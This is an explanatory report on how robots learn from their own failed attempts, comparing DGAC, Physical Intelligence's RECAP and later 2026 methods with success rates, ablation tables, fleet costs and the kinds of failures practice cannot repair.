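Chen and colleagues tested five tasks on a Stretch mobile robot: putting away socks, moving a vegetable into a rice cooker, taking a drink out of a microwave, wiping a table, and dropping a ball through a hoop. They tested two more on a Franka robot arm, putting an object in a box and sweeping objects into a dustpan. Each policy had 15 trials per task. Average success rose from 40.0% (42 of 105 trials) with demonstrations alone to 81.0% (85 of 105) after two rounds of DGAC.

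On the five Stretch tasks, the success rate rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after the first round and 85.3% after the second. In the microwave task, the first round fixed a bad grasp. The robot then got far enough to put the drink down in the wrong place, which the second round fixed.

The researchers also tried other ways of using failures. Every row of this table except the first uses the same recorded attempts, world model and value model.

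| Use of the failed attempts | Success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| None, demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| Labelled but not corrected | 62.7% |
| Corrected by copying the similar successful movement | 58.7% |
| Supplemented with imagined attempts by the current policy | 70.7% |
| Corrected with a random proposal | 52.0% |
| Corrected with the lowest-scoring proposal | 48.0% |
| Corrected with the highest-scoring proposal (DGAC) | 85.3% |

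The 70.7% row follows the approach of RISE, an earlier method in which the world model generates whole attempts and training uses only those with high predicted value. DGAC succeeded in 64 of 75 trials, and the RISE-style alternative succeeded in 53. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 2 to 28 percentage points, so DGAC is probably better, but its advantage could be small. RISE with its own video model reached 76.0%, close enough to DGAC's result that the difference could be due to chance.

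The researchers also tested recovery directly by putting the robot back into 30 failed states and having it carry out a single proposed movement before the original policy took over again. The robot went on to succeed from 19 of the 30 states with the highest-scoring proposal, 10 with the middle one and 1 with the lowest. The models can therefore distinguish good repairs from bad ones, at least near the robot's own failures, although more than a third of the top proposals still didn't save the attempt.

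### How much the human video contributed

To test whether human video was responsible, the researchers varied the data that the networks learned from before any practice. The robot data in the table comes from DROID, in an amount matched to the human video.

| First training of the policy | First training of the world model and value model | Success on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.0% |
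| Half the human video | Half the human video | 60.0% |
| Robot data | Robot data | 61.3% |
| Robot data | Human video | 69.3% |
| Human video | Human video | 85.3% |

Human video clearly helped the system as a whole, but its contribution to judging repairs is less certain. Switching only the world model and value model from robot data to human video added 6 successes in 75 trials, which could be due to chance. Switching the policy as well added another 12. The policy both starts the practice and proposes the repairs, so the additional 12 successes could come from either role.

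DGAC also improved π0.5, a policy its makers had trained on a large amount of robot data. Its success rate rose from 68.0% without corrections to 88.0% with them. The world model and value model were again trained on human video, but the researchers didn't test π0.5 with models trained on robot data instead.

The three human datasets may contain some slips and repairs, but Chen and colleagues don't count them. They suggest that human video helped because it shows a wider range of objects and household scenes. If they are right, clean video could be useful for learning how drawers and socks behave, as long as the robot supplies the failures. The video wasn't enough on its own, since success fell to 65.3% without the three hours of robot practice.

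### RECAP: practice with occasional coaching

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses practice on a larger scale. Its RECAP method combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how RECAP determines which actions to encourage.

A person labels each attempt as a success or failure. A value network then learns to predict the remaining number of steps to success, as a negative number, with a large penalty for failure. The advantage of the actions over the next N steps is:

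advantage = −N + V(after N steps) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a box has 1,000 steps left. If the prediction falls to 900 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot did better than expected. If the robot instead crumples a flap and the prediction rises to 1,050 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −100. The policy trains on both stretches, each labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold, and receives the positive label when it runs. Human corrections are always labeled positive.

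This can trace a failure to a mistake made well before it. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a summary of the work, gives the example of a robot using an espresso machine. If the robot picks up the coffee holder at the wrong angle, it will struggle to insert it later, so the value should drop at the grasp. Labelling short stretches may also explain why RECAP benefits from failures, whereas π0 did worse after Park and colleagues labelled only whole episodes as successes or failures.

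Adding the robot's experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Successes per hour depend on both speed and reliability, so the increase doesn't show how much came from better recovery. The company's summary describes the robot putting back extra cardboard sheets that had stuck together and refolding boxes after mistakes, but the robot could have learned this from the demonstrations or takeovers.

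The best evidence that practice alone helps comes from a test in which the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

The baseline without corrections that DGAC was compared against, which scored 62.7%, was a version of RECAP that had only 40 attempts per task to learn from and no human takeovers. The comparison shows that DGAC does more with a small amount of practice, but it doesn't show that DGAC would beat RECAP if RECAP had hundreds of attempts.

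### What followed in 2026

In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), Physical Intelligence reduced the practice needed by leaving the large model unchanged and training two small networks to adjust its movements during the hardest part of a task. The paper reports that 400 to 1,000 attempts raised success at driving in a small screw, which didn't always stand upright, from 20% to 65%.

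Practice also changed how the robot dealt with a miss. When plugging in a network cable, the original policy often approached the socket, backed off, adjusted and tried again. After practice, it usually went straight in, and if it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug until it went in. Nobody had demonstrated the wiggling. In this report's terms, practice replaced a recovery and retry with a correction. A recording of careful retries would have taught the robot a slower method than the one it found through practice.

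In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained the company's next general model on demonstrations, human video, failures and the attempts that RECAP's robots had made while learning. People scored the quality of each episode from 1 to 5 and marked segments that contained a mistake. When the model runs, its instructions specify a quality of 5 and no mistakes. This single model matched the separate RECAP policies on their own tasks. It did worse on all of those tasks when the researchers removed either the robots' attempts or the labels, so a robot's failures can remain useful to later models if people label them.

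*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) dropped the human corrections during practice and used up to 96 robots at once. When a robot fails, software takes about three seconds of video from just before the attempt ended, finds similar moments in successful attempts by any robot, and trains on those moments more often. Like DGAC, the method searches for similar successes, but it generates no new proposals or predictions, so the fleet can learn a repair only if some robot has already carried it out.

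Human takeovers raised average success on five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%, and it rose to 97.3% after this practice began. Most of the total gain therefore came from people's corrections.

Practice can also make a policy worse. The starting policy succeeded at packing a phone into its box 79.2% of the time. Practice with 96 robots raised the success rate to 98.3%, and practice with 16 raised it to 86.7%, but with eight it fell below the starting level. When 16 robots trained on a random selection of their successes and ignored their failures, it dropped to 64.2%.

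### What practice costs

The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a single day. Operators labelled the results and reset the scenes. The fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, including joint, battery and sensor failures, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. Pauses between attempts took up much more. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were working, so almost a third of the fleet was idle.

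Small projects have the same problem. In Xu and colleagues' cable test, collecting 5 minutes of practice on the difficult part took about 40 minutes. They also note that every failure adds wear.

With DGAC, the robot doesn't have to try every proposed repair, but it still has to fail once before it has anything to correct. That is acceptable when the robot is handling a sock, but not when it is handling a pan of hot oil.

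### Failures that practice can't repair

Chen and colleagues examined 37 of their robot's failures to see which ones DGAC could use. Their cutoff between small and larger deviations averaged 3 centimetres from a successful path.

| State after the mistake | Failed attempts | Attempts that supplied corrections | Share of moments used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviation | 14 | 14 | 55% |
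| Larger deviation | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Task no longer possible | 8 | 3 | 18% |

DGAC works best when the robot has almost succeeded. After a larger mistake, there is less chance that any successful attempt passed through a similar scene. DGAC also can't plan repairs that take many coordinated movements, because it plans only 30 steps ahead. It might move a gripper to a missed sock, but it would struggle to plan how to empty a jammed drawer.

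In eight of the failures, no movement could have rescued the task. DGAC rejected most moments from these attempts, but the remaining moments supplied about 7% of its training corrections. These corrections teach the robot to continue as if the task were still possible. After breaking its only egg, a robot should stop or ask for another, but neither action would bring the predicted scene closer to a finished omelette.

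Practice also can't teach a robot to handle a mistake that never comes up. If a mistake happens once in 100 attempts, the chance of seeing it in DGAC's 40 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If it happens once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 4%. A fleet that makes 9,834 attempts would see the rarer mistake about ten times, but only if its practice conditions allow the mistake to happen. Recorded recoveries would therefore be most valuable for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise.
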